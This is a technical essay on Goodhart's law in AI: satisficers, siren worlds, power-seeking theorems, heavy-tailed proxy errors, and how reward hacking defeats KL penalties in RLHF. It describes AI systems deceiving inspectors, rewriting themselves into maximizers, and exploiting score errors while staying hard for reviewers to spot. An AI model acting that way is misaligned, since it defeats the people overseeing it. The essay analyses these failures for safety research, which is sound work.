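A threshold on the score does not prevent extremal Goodhart effects, because optimization can enter at another stage. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has to fill a cauldron, with a threshold that admits both adding four buckets of water and flooding the room. If one of the algorithms that suggest strategies also minimizes its own disk space, it might suggest the flood, perhaps because a program that keeps pouring is shorter than one that counts to four and stops. Both strategies would pass the later stages, so a criterion unrelated to the task would determine which one the AI carries out.

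The same thing can happen if designers choose the cheapest passing plan, which they might do in the hope of getting a modest one. Suppose a signed detour for ambulances costs money and adds nothing to U. The cheapest passing plan will leave out the detour and every other precaution that costs money without raising U, even though the plan's score will be modest.

Armstrong's *unoptimised vs antioptimised* (2015) argues that most satisficers have little drive to optimize above their threshold but may do it anyway, because nothing penalizes it. A safe design would need a rule under which transforming the world scores worse than lazily finishing the job. Such a rule is hard to write because a very small action, such as building a second agent, can set off a great deal of optimization. One reader suggested making the AI minimize its use of processor time. Armstrong answered that an AI can use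 very little processor time to create other agents without this restriction.

### Siren worlds

Nobody intends harm in the cauldron example, but Armstrong's thought experiment of siren worlds begins with a search run by a malicious superintelligent AI. The AI designs possible future worlds and shows them to human inspectors, together with a way of bringing each one about. If the inspectors approve a world, the AI honestly carries out the plan for it, so it can only choose which worlds to show them. The inspectors' values, tests and clever ways of looking for trouble are far simpler than an entire future. The AI can therefore design a world that passes every test and put as much suffering as possible where the tests don't reach.

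No malicious AI is needed, because if siren worlds are possible, any search through all possible worlds will come across them. The search will also find what Armstrong calls marketing worlds, which need not conceal any deliberate evil but in which everything is devoted to making a good impression. Armstrong compares two superintelligences competing for the inspectors' approval, one with a group of happy people who make their own decisions and the other with human-like puppets that can display any feeling on command. The puppets will score higher on whatever the inspectors measure.

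A marketing world beats a good world when the inspectors rank worlds by how well they do on the tests, so accepting any world that does well enough removes its advantage. A siren world, however, only has to pass. Siren worlds are rare, so inspectors who choose at random among acceptable worlds will probably avoid them, but that rarity doesn't protect the inspectors if the malicious AI chooses.

Armstrong therefore favours either choosing at random among the acceptable worlds or searching fewer worlds. Suppose one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A random sample of 10^110 worlds would contain about 10^10 acceptable ones and almost certainly no dangerous ones. A sample of 10^130 would contain about 10^10 dangerous ones, any of which could be the world the inspectors rate highest. Another way to limit the search is to consider only the worlds that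 might result from 25 yes-or-no decisions. These number about 33.6 million, so a dangerous one is unlikely to be among them, as long as none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that itself optimizes for passing inspection.

Searching fewer worlds doesn't raise the proportion of good ones, which is what matters for a random choice. A smaller sample does help when a search looks for the most impressive world, or the most harmful one, because the search can't choose a world outside the sample. Both remedies depend on dangerous worlds being much rarer than acceptable ones. Armstrong expects this because dangerous worlds have to meet very specific requirements. That reason is plausible, but the numbers are illustrations, and no one has measured the real proportions.

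### Passing by becoming a maximizer

An agent that can rewrite itself has another way to pass. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, points out that, in general,

E[U, given an agent that maximizes U] ≥ E[U, given an agent that satisfices U].

A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer has a complicated strategy for reaching its threshold, it could turn itself into a maximizer and leave the strategy to its new self. This assumes that it can easily rewrite itself and that other agents won't penalize it for being a maximizer.

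The argument shows that becoming a maximizer is often a passing plan. Despite the title, it doesn't show that a satisficer would generally prefer this plan to the others. If the agent can also reach its threshold by staying as it is, it is indifferent between the two plans, and the selection rule determines which one it follows.

In some cases, though, an agent can pass only by rewriting itself. A reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show who needs an expected 9 paperclips. The host tosses a coin. If Sally loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she will accept the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would hold out for 10 and so expects (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally therefore turns herself into a maximizer. She could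 instead commit to a strategy before the show, but the only strategy that passes is the one a maximizer would follow.

Another reader objected that the result depends on what the threshold applies to. A gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips produces an expected 10, so an agent that needs an expected 9 may accept it. An agent that cares only about the first nine paperclips would value the gamble at 9 × 10^−100 and prefer nine paperclips for certain. That agent has no reason to turn itself into an ordinary paperclip maximizer, which would accept such gambles. But, like the car-painting AI, it would still take extreme measures to become slightly more certain that it had its nine paperclips.

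The criteria for tiling agents concern expected scores, so Armstrong's argument applies to them. Yudkowsky notes that a satisficer can approve another satisficer as its successor, but can also approve other kinds of successor. A later post by Armstrong, *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, describes a satisficer with a lower and an upper bound that does not turn directly into a maximizer, though Armstrong doesn't consider the design directly useful.

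A satisficer might also become something other than a maximizer of U. Armstrong describes an agent that can reach its threshold by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. For almost any unrelated goal, either an agent that maximizes it or one that minimizes it would still press the button. The original agent could therefore turn itself into whichever one would press it and still pass.

### What a random draw tends to pick

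*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a rule can have a systematic tendency even when it gives every passing plan the same chance, which leaves no room for laziness or malice.

They illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can reach one of three final outcomes: immediate death, a cherry or an apple. A utility function assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order, and a satisficer picks at random among those worth at least 3. In two of the six possible assignments, death is worth 0, so the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits both pass, so it survives half the time. Survival is therefore at least as likely as death under every assignment, and more likely under two.

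The general theorem concerns two sets of options, A and B, where B contains n copies of A. A copy is what A becomes when some of the outcomes swap labels. Here A is death and B is the two fruits, so n is 2. Across all the ways of reassigning any utility function's values to the outcomes, those that make a satisficer more likely to choose from B outnumber those that make it more likely to choose from A by at least n to 1. Turner and Tadepalli interpret this as a tendency to seek power, because an agent that stays alive or gains resources usually has more outcomes available to it. They prove similar results for agents that maximize utility, minimize it, or take the best of several random draws.

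The theorem requires finite sets of options and swaps that leave the full set of options unchanged. Having more options is also not enough, because the larger set must contain copies of the smaller one. For example, if A is a guaranteed cherry and B consists of two different gambles between an apple and a banana, B has more options but contains no copy of A, since swapping labels can't turn a certainty into a gamble.

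Changing the threshold in the Pac-Man example does not change a random satisficer's average chance of choosing a fruit. With a threshold of 6, only the outcome worth 10 passes, and it is a fruit in four of the six assignments. With a threshold of 0, all three outcomes pass, and two are fruits. With a threshold of 3, the average over the six assignments is again two thirds. The assignments treat all three outcomes alike, so each has the same average chance of being chosen at any threshold that at least one outcome passes. Lowering the threshold therefore does not make the satisficer favour the smaller set on average.

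The result holds only on average. Thorstad (2026) criticizes an earlier theorem about agents that maximize reward in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, and the criticisms largely apply here too. An agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about its behaviour from what it would do if those values were assigned to different outcomes. For example, an agent that values being shut down above everything else will shut down, even if most reassignments of its values would have kept it running.

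Thorstad also shows that the conclusion depends on how one counts states. If the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does harmless things like counting sheep and can never leave, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If agents would do that, the danger is easy to avoid, but if they would recognise that entering Dreamland amounts to being switched off, counting states is a poor way to predict their behaviour. The result for the Pac-Man satisficer has the same weakness, since dividing death into ten different deaths lowers its average chance of survival from two thirds to one sixth.

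The theorem therefore gives the designers of a particular score a reason to ask what most of the passing plans have in common, but the answer doesn't follow from the theorem. Choosing "at random" is also an incomplete rule until someone decides how to count the plans or how much weight each one gets.

### When a modest threshold works

Modest thresholds still have advantages. A planner that needs only 20 kilometres has no reason to pursue a record, and ordinary plans may well be the easiest to find. If a tenth of the engineers' usual schedules reach 20 kilometres, a search that tries them one by one and takes the first that passes needs ten attempts on average. The chance that it fails 100 times in a row is about 0.003 percent, so it will almost never reach an unusual plan. Strange plans also tend to take more work to invent and carry out. Even a siren world needs both suffering and the machinery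 to hide it, while a good world needs neither.

Asking for several things at once may strengthen the case. One of Armstrong's readers argued that an agent required to secure satisfactory amounts of hundreds of things people value would have difficulty ruining the rest, because whatever the list leaves out is probably entangled with something on it. Armstrong replied that an agent can combine such requirements into a single threshold on the smallest surplus. The requirements can take that form, but the reader's point was about the score's error, which may well be smaller when the score covers more of what people value.

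The case for modest thresholds holds if ordinary plans pass fairly often and the search starts with them and stops early. If only one ordinary schedule in a million passes, the search may well find a strange plan first. The case also requires that no stage of the search rank plans by a measure that happens to favour harmful ones, and that harmful plans be harder to find or carry out than harmless ones. This last condition is the most doubtful for a very capable system, which might be able to close all the roads to a hospital as easily as leave them open.

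Designers who control the search can try to build in these conditions. *aspiration based non maximizing ai agent designs* proposes agents that use explicit safety criteria, such as how much a policy changes the environment and how novel its behaviour is, to choose among the policies that meet their goal. Armstrong thought a selection rule like this, which actively counts against extreme plans, was necessary. Its success depends on how well the criteria capture what makes a plan dangerous.

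With an untrusted suggester, the designers don't control the search. The verifier receives one plan and one proof, which could be identical whether the suggester took the first ordinary schedule that passed or searched a billion plans for the most harmful one. The designers could demand a list of passing plans and pick one at random, but the suggester could fill the list with flawed plans. Random drawing does bound expected harm when the plans come from a base distribution the designers trust, so to get the average of 8.9 they need to control the source of the plans as well as the draw.

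## Theorems on passing a high threshold: light and heavy tails

Suppose the designers control both the source of the plans and the draw. They draw plans from the base distribution until one has U ≥ t, then carry out that plan. Its expected value is E[V | U ≥ t], the mean of V over the passing set, weighted by probability under the base distribution. The theorems below describe how this mean changes as t rises.

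### When value and error are independent

In *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Thomas and Kwa assume that a plan's value V has a finite mean and is independent of its error X. They prove one theorem for light-tailed errors and another for heavy-tailed errors.

The theorem for light tails requires Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) to tend to zero as t grows, where X is the error. Normal errors and errors with a fixed maximum satisfy this condition. When it holds and V has no upper limit, the average of V over the passing plans grows without limit as t rises, whatever the shape of V's tail. The condition is slightly stricter than light-tailedness, since an exponential error is light-tailed but fails it. Each further unit of exponential error reduces the probability by the same factor, so the ratio stays constant.

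For thick tails, X must be subexponential, which means that a very large sum of two independent copies almost always comes from just one of them, as with the city populations. V must also have a lighter tail than X by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, t^p · Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) must tend to zero. Under these conditions

E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞,

so a very strict threshold yields plans no better on average than no threshold at all. (Kwa and colleagues prove a related result for training with a penalty on KL divergence.) If V has the heavier tail by the same margin, the roles are reversed, and it is the error that returns to its ordinary average.

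The linear factor matters. Suppose that Pr(V > x) = x^−2.5 and Pr(X > x) = x^−2 for x ≥ 1, so that V's tail is lighter by a factor of only √x. At t = 10,000, about 1 percent of the passing plans pass because V is large. Each of those is worth about 10,000 or more, which lifts the average value of passing plans above 100. This average keeps growing with t, even though a growing share of plans pass because of the error X.

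Independence also guarantees that selection never lowers the average below E[V]. For any fixed error x, a plan passes if V ≥ t − x, and discarding the plans with lower V cannot lower the mean. One reader objected to the name "catastrophic Goodhart" because the outcome is no worse than not optimizing, which is where everyone started. Thomas and Kwa replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model completely loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that the starting point may itself be terrible if it means a very capable system doing something random to the world. For the road planner, the starting point is tolerable if the base distribution consists of the engineers' usual schedules, but it may not be if the distribution consists of every pattern of closures a suggester could write down.

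They also said that they consider extremal Goodhart more important overall, but that they hadn't set out to model it. Their theorems show how much can go wrong without extremal Goodhart.

### Why one term takes over

Most plans that reach a high total do so in the least improbable way. Suppose the tails of V and X both fall roughly like e^(−x^c), and the total must reach 100. With c = 2, getting 50 from each has a probability of about e^(−5,000), while getting all 100 from one has a probability of about e^(−10,000). Passing plans therefore combine a fairly large V with a fairly large X. With c = 1/2, an even split has a probability of about e^(−14.1) and a single large term about e^(−10), so nearly all of the total comes from one term. If the error has the heavier tail, the large term is usually the error.

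Thomas and Kwa's proof for thick tails makes this precise by dividing the plans according to V. If V is very negative, X must exceed t by a wide margin, which is too rare to matter. Plans where V and X are both moderately large are negligible when errors are subexponential. Plans where V alone is close to t are also too rare, because V's tail is much lighter than X's. That leaves plans with an ordinary V and an enormous X. The tail of X is so flat there that a plan with V = 2 is hardly more likely to pass than one with V = −2, so passing gives almost no information about V.

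### A calculation at t = 10

Let V be standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let X be independent of it. Then the average has an exact form:

E[V | U ≥ t] = f_U(t) / Pr(U ≥ t),

where f_U is the probability density of U. To derive this, hold X fixed at x. The plan passes if V ≥ t − x, and the integral of vφ(v) from t − x upwards is φ(t − x), where φ is the standard normal density. Averaging φ(t − x) over X gives the density of U at t, and dividing by the chance of passing gives the mean.

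If X is also standard normal, U is normal with variance 2. For large t, the ratio is then close to t/2 + 1/t, which is 5.1 at t = 10. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (Lu and Smits, 2026) gives an exact formula for normal variables, which produces the same figure. On average, value and error contribute equally to the scores of the passing plans.

Suppose instead that Pr(X > x) = x^−2 for x ≥ 1. V is rarely more than a few units from zero, so at a high threshold we can ignore it when estimating the density and the tail of U. The density is then about 2/t³ and the chance of passing is about 1/t². Their ratio is 2/t, or 0.2 at t = 10. Including the variation in V raises this only to 0.21.

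| Threshold t | Average V, normal error | Average V, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

The comparison at t = 10 makes the normal error look somewhat better than it should, because the same threshold is far stricter with that error. About one plan in 1.3 trillion passes, compared with one in 97 with the power-law error. A threshold of 3.3 would let one in 97 pass with the normal error, and those plans would be worth 1.9 on average, which is still about nine times as much as with the power-law error.

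### When more selection lowers the value

With the power-law error, the average rises and then falls. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) traces such curves for several pairs of distributions and follows the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring plans. The paper calls the effect weak if this correlation falls to about zero, strong if it becomes negative, and infinite if the average V falls without limit.

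A vanishing correlation does not necessarily indicate harm. In the normal example, the correlation between U and V is 0.71 over all plans and only about 0.13 among those with U ≥ 10, yet those plans are worth 5.1 on average. The score is nearly useless for ranking plans within that group, but it was useful for excluding the rest.

When V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with mean 0.1, the mean V of passing plans is 0.90 at every threshold above 1, so raising the threshold further neither helps nor hurts. An exponential error that exceeds a given amount does so by 0.1 on average, whatever the amount, so a higher threshold leaves the distribution of V among passing plans unchanged.

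A power-law error gives the strong effect. Suppose V is still uniform and Pr(X > x) = (0.1/x)^2.5 for x ≥ 0.1. The average V among passing plans rises from 0.5 to 0.88 at a threshold of 1.1, but falls to 0.64 at a threshold of 2 and 0.55 at 5. The correlation becomes negative because plans with a low V tend to pass by more. They need larger errors to pass, and power-law errors overshoot in proportion to the size needed.

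El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyse log-normal errors, whose logarithm is normal. Their numerical results suggest that the average V rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. But the average must eventually return to 0.5 by Thomas and Kwa's theorem, which applies because a log-normal error is subexponential and V here can't exceed 1.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) introduces the term "benign" and redefines "weak" and "strong", so the same case can have a different name than under the earlier definitions. The effect is now benign if the correlation vanishes but the average V still approaches V's maximum, or grows without limit if V has none. It is weak if the average stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if the average approaches the minimum.

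| Case | Average V as t rises | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal V, normal error | rises without limit | weak | benign |
| Uniform V, exponential error | levels off below the maximum | weak | weak |
| Uniform V, power-law error | rises, then falls back to its unselected level | strong | weak |
| Thicker-tailed errors for worse plans | can fall without limit | infinite | strong |

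Saumard and Wellner (2017), in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on $\mathbb{R}^2$*, start from a theorem that Bradley Efron proved in 1965 about log-concave variables. A variable is log-concave if the logarithm of its density never curves upwards, as with normal, uniform and exponential variables. If V and X are log-concave and independent, the average V among plans that score exactly s never falls as s rises. Raising a threshold therefore never lowers the average V of the plans that pass, at ordinary thresholds as well as in the limit.

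### What survives when value and error are related

The assumption that V and X are independent is hard to defend for plans. Thomas and Kwa, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, expect complicated or highly optimized plans to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, which would make both V and X more variable for the same plans. They note that dependence can also help, since some very good plans may be easy to evaluate, and they give formal proofs as an example. However, a proof about U does not limit X.

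The guarantee that selection never leaves the average V below its unselected average can fail even when the error averages zero at each value of V. In Thomas and Kwa's own counterexample, V is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a density that falls off exponentially on both sides. Plans with V ≥ 0 have no error. A plan with a negative V scores V² or 2V − V² with equal probability, so its error averages zero. A plan worth −5 therefore scores 25 half the time, and plans that do so are far more common than plans actually worth 25. With a threshold of 25, the average V of the plans that pass is about −6, and it falls without limit as the threshold rises.

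In an example from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is thicker for worse plans. The average V again falls without limit. Designers who checked only the error's mean and variance at each level of V would not detect the problem.

The favourable result for light tails survives in part. For jointly normal V and X, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that at high thresholds

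E[V | U ≥ t] ≈ t · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U).

They assume Var(V) > Var(X), which guarantees that the numerator is positive, so the average V grows without limit whatever the covariance. (Saumard and Wellner's extension of Efron's theorem to dependent variables leads to the same numerator for normal pairs.) They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but this goes beyond what they prove. Suppose V has variance 1, X has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5. U then has variance 2, as in the calculation at t = 10, but the formula gives −t/4. At t = 10 the passing plans are worth about −2.5 on average, instead of 5.1, although all the variables are normal.

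Even without a negative covariance, light tails do not guarantee that the average V of passing plans keeps growing with the threshold. In an example from a comment on Thomas and Kwa's post, V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If the error had variance 4 everywhere, the average V would grow by about a fifth of a point for each point of threshold. Removing the error from the best and worst plans stops that growth, because a mediocre plan with a lucky error is now much likelier to pass a high threshold than an excellent plan with no error. The average tends to 1, not 0 as the comment states, because plans near the top of the middle range need slightly less luck, but it is bounded either way.

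A heavy-tailed error doesn't determine the outcome either. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which V is exponential with mean 1 and low values of V tend to come with large errors. As the threshold t rises, the average V of the plans that pass falls towards 0, its minimum, instead of returning to 1. They find that it falls faster with t when the error's tail is lighter. But in the limit, this average is about equal to the fraction of plans that pass, whichever power law the error follows. A lighter tail gives a lower average at the same t only because fewer plans pass.

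A score with a heavy-tailed error can also remain useful if the error depends on V. Suppose V is standard normal and X = e^V, so the error is log-normal. If an error with that distribution were independent of V, the average V of passing plans would fall toward zero as the threshold rose. Here, however, U rises with V, so the score ranks every plan correctly even though it greatly overstates the value of high-scoring plans. A plan scores at least 10 only if V is at least 2.07. Passing plans are worth about 2.4 on average, and a higher threshold always yields better ones.

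Lu and Smits prove a result that holds however the error depends on V. They multiply a given error by a constant and adjust the threshold so that the same fraction of plans passes. A larger constant then never raises the average V of the passing plans, or the share of them whose V exceeds any given standard. Shrinking the error makes plans above some level of V more likely to pass and plans below it less likely. Designers who can shrink all their errors in proportion should therefore do so, whatever the tails look like. At a fixed threshold the result can fail, because the number of passing plans also changes. For independent normal variables, it fails only if the threshold is so low that more than about 80 percent of plans would pass without any error.

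### Thresholds short of the limit, and other ways of choosing

Most of these theorems describe the limit as t goes to infinity, and a fixed threshold may be too low for that limit to apply. With the power-law error in the table, about 17 percent of plans pass a threshold of 3, and their average V is 0.84, compared with 0 for all plans. This is close to the highest average that any threshold gives. The score is therefore useful at this threshold, though a designer who read only the limit theorem might conclude that it was worthless.

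The limiting formulas can also be poor approximations. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's exponential example, if the error has the tail x^−2, the formula gives an average V of 0.01 at t = 10. The true average is about 0.14, because roughly one in 80 passing plans passes due to a high V, of about 10. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the strong effect took more selection to appear when V and X both follow power laws and the error has a much heavier tail than V. With the error's standard deviation at 1/256 of V's, the effect appeared only when selection kept about one plan in four million.

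This makes it hard to accept the rule of thumb they draw from their other cases, that if the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49 percent may be counter-productive. The overall correlation does not determine the point at which stricter selection stops helping. For independent normal variables, stricter selection always helps, and in their own power-law example the turning point comes far later than the rule implies.

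Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate that point in advance, because the tail of the error depends on V, and designers use a score because they can't write V down. They also think the strong effect is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along the many dimensions that the score leaves out. The first argument is convincing for the far tail. Engineers who rate a few hundred ordinary schedules can learn a lot about typical errors, but almost nothing about errors that occur once in a billion plans. The second claim is more speculative because, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, and no theorem shows that omitted dimensions produce heavy tails. Measurements are needed to find out whether the scores in use have such tails.

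All these averages assume that the passing plan is drawn at random. In the power-law example at t = 10, a random passing plan is worth 0.2 on average, but a suggester that has found 1,000 passing plans and wants the worst can expect to find one worth about −3. With the normal error, the worst of 1,000 passing plans would still be worth about 2.8, since only one passing plan in two or three trillion has a negative value. Light, independent errors thus give some protection even against a hostile suggester, though an exhaustive search would remove it.

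A suggester that takes the highest score can also do badly when V and X are related. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose score underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 random settings, the score and the true value had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest score, 61,099, had a true value of 986, while the best setting had a true value of 56,539.

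*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general result about maximizers. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes its expected score causes a catastrophe unless the score carries an astronomical number of bits of information about what the designers want. But for any positive amount of information, some score lets an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities improve on the status quo. The paper models limited capabilities by keeping the agent's behaviour close to a uniformly random choice of policy.

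## Why a penalty for departing from normal behaviour can fail

Developers of language models seldom draw outputs from a base distribution until one passes a threshold. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they start with a model that already writes sensible text and fit a second model, the reward model, to people's ratings of its answers. They then train the first model to maximize

E[U] − β · D_KL(P‖Q),

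where U is the reward model's score, Q is the base policy (the model's behaviour before this training), P is its behaviour afterwards, and β is the weight of the penalty.

Staying close to Q is meant to avoid large errors. People rated the kind of answer that the base policy gives, so the score should be fairly accurate for such answers. A KL penalty seems well suited to this. If Q is the engineers' usual schedules, which never close every road to the hospital, a road planner with any chance of closing them all would incur an infinite penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can work when errors are light-tailed and independent of V, but can fail completely when they are heavy-tailed.

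### When the penalty works

If Z, the average of e^(U/β) under Q, is finite, the objective has a single best policy:

P(x) = Q(x) · e^(U(x)/β) / Z.

This policy multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1.

If V and X are independent, the factor splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β), so V has the same distribution as it would if the score had no error. The error still adds to the KL divergence. If V and X are also both standard normal, the best policy has an average V of 1/β and a divergence of 1/β² nats. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the average V from 1 to 2 and the divergence from 1 nat to 4.

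The theorem for this case assumes that V and X are independent and light-tailed, that V has no upper limit, and that U has a continuous distribution. Under these assumptions, the average V of the best policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. Strictly speaking, as with thresholds, the tails must be a little lighter than the definition of "light-tailed" requires. For example, with an exponential error of mean 1, Z is infinite once β is 1 or less, so there is no best policy. Normal errors don't cause this problem.

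*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if the score's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, its average can rise by at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence. A large gain in score therefore requires a large departure from the base policy.

Independence matters here, as it does for thresholds. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy changes the average V by the covariance, under Q, between V and e^(U/β)/Z. For jointly normal variables this equals (Var(V) + Cov(V, X))/β, which has the same numerator as the formula for high thresholds. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the average V changes by −0.5/β, so loosening the penalty by lowering β steadily lowers the average V.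 *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a two-point example in which training with such a penalty lowers the rate of acceptable answers, although the reward had looked predictive.

### How a heavy tail defeats it

Suppose the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any M and any ε > 0, some policy has an average score above M and a KL divergence from the base policy below ε. They also prove that if V is light-tailed, its average approaches the base policy's as the divergence goes to zero. Together, these results mean that a policy can score arbitrarily high and stay arbitrarily close to the base policy while being worth almost no more than it. The results don't require V and X to be independent, and they apply to language models whose score depends only on the finished text.

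The construction is simple. Let p = Pr(U > s) be the probability that the base policy scores above some high value s. The new policy picks one of these high-scoring outputs with a larger probability, δ, and otherwise picks one of the rest. Within each group it keeps the base policy's proportions. If ordinary scores are small compared with s, the average score rises by at least about δs. The KL divergence is

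δ log(δ/p) + (1 − δ) log((1 − δ)/(1 − p)).

The second term is slightly negative, so the divergence is at most δ log(δ/p).

Suppose the base policy's score U has the tail Pr(U > s) = s^−2, and take s = 10^6 and δ = 10^−5. The base policy then scores above a million once in 10^12 outputs, and the new policy does so with probability δ, or once in 100,000. This raises the average score by at least 10, for a penalty of about 0.00015 nats. If the score had an exponential tail, e^−s, the penalty for the same change would be about 10 nats. The table shows other ways of gaining at least 10 points.

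| High score s | Share of outputs above s | KL divergence, power-law tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 10^6 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |
| 10^9 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000002 | 10.0 |

Each point of score costs at most about log(1/p)/s nats. For a heavy tail this ratio goes to zero as s grows, but for the exponential tail it stays at 1. (The cheapest way to add 10 points with the exponential tail costs 7.6 nats, and it changes the whole distribution instead of a few outputs.)

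The gain in V is tiny because so few outputs change. If V is exponential with mean 1, even the highest-V outputs with a total probability of 10^−12 have an average V of only 28.6. Picking one of them once in 100,000 times raises the overall average V by about 0.0003.

The loss can be much larger if V has a heavy tail on the bad side. If the high-scoring outputs were disasters with a V of −10^8 each, choosing one of them once in 100,000 times would lower the average V by 1,000, making the result far worse than the base policy.

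*Correlated Proxies* (2024) attributes the weakness to the logarithm in the KL penalty, which makes the penalty grow slowly as the ratio between two probabilities increases. The policy in the example makes its favourite outputs ten million times likelier, but the natural logarithm of ten million is only about 16. The chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, is about 100 for the same policy.

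### No best policy, and no closest one

With a heavy-tailed score, the training objective has no maximum, because the score can rise without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero. Raising β doesn't help, because Z is infinite at every β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that their formula for the best policy's gain places no restriction on the distribution of scores, but the formula needs a finite Z. Proofs that a system can learn efficiently under a KL penalty also often assume light tails, and *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) lists heavy tails as a problem for future work.

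The same construction undermines an obvious way to choose a satisficing policy. Suppose designers require an average score of at least 10 and choose the passing policy closest to the base policy. All the power-law policies in the table pass, and those further down are closer to the base policy, so the rule favours rarer and more extreme outputs without end. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about objectives that reward the average score only up to a limit. Near that limit, reducing the divergence improves the objective more than raising the score does, and V returns to the base policy's level.

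This doesn't happen if every output must reach the threshold. A policy then can't make up for ordinary outputs with a few that have enormous scores. The passing policy closest to the base policy samples only from outputs that reach the threshold, in the same relative proportions as the base policy.

### A policy that looks normal

A reviewer who reads 1,000 outputs of the example policy has about a 1 percent chance of seeing one of the extra high-scoring ones. An earlier post by Kwa, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, first suggested that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by its behaviour. A commenter objected that training could hardly produce the policy without trying some of the extreme outputs, and that scores high enough to matter would be easy to spot as outliers. The commenter allowed an exception for a model that inferred how outputs were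 scored and went straight to an extreme output it had never tried, but considered this more speculative.

Kwa accepted the criticism and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but still worried about future training methods in which an agent might, for example, simulate situations internally, where developers can't see the scores. The commenter's point applies well to systems that log every score, since a score of a million stands out even if the text looks harmless. It applies less well to an untrusted suggester, because the designers may not see its search.

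### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence will more likely both grow during training, in which case V may grow too.

The extreme policies are also hard to find by trial and error, though a system that can reason about the score does not have this limit. If a training run draws a million outputs from the base policy, the chance that at least one scores above 10^6 is about one in a million, but the chance that at least one scores above 1,000 is 63 percent. Ordinary training is therefore more likely to reach the upper rows of the table, where the divergence is larger and the odd outputs are common enough for a reviewer to notice.

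Developers sometimes adjust β to hold the divergence near a target. In that case, Kwa and colleagues expect V to stay near the base policy's level. They imagine an AI that can adjust the quality of its answers and how often and how severely it exploits errors. Suppose the limit is 1 nat, and raising the average of a standard normal V to q uses q²/2 nats. Using the full nat on quality gives a q of 1.41. Halving q leaves 0.75 nats, enough to make 1 percent of outputs score above about 2 × 10^17 through an error with a power-law tail.

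That gives the policy a strong incentive to sacrifice quality, but it doesn't have to sacrifice much. A q of 1.4 leaves 0.02 nats unused, and with a heavy tail even 0.02 nats allows an unlimited score. The effect on V depends on which of these directions training takes.

Trained models are often far from the best policy. On a summarization task and a safety task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that models trained with two common algorithms, PPO and GRPO, scored well below the theoretical maximum at every divergence they tested.

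Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made the scores used in training heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to a power of 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which left the ranking of answers unchanged. With a KL penalty, the ratings from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base policy. With a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which weighs large probability ratios more heavily, the ratings levelled off.

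This is evidence that heavy tails can spoil real training, but not quite in the way the theorem describes, since the collapse came as the divergence grew. The comparison also somewhat favours the Rényi penalty. Rényi divergence of the orders used is never smaller than KL divergence, so giving both penalties the same weight makes the Rényi penalty at least as strict.

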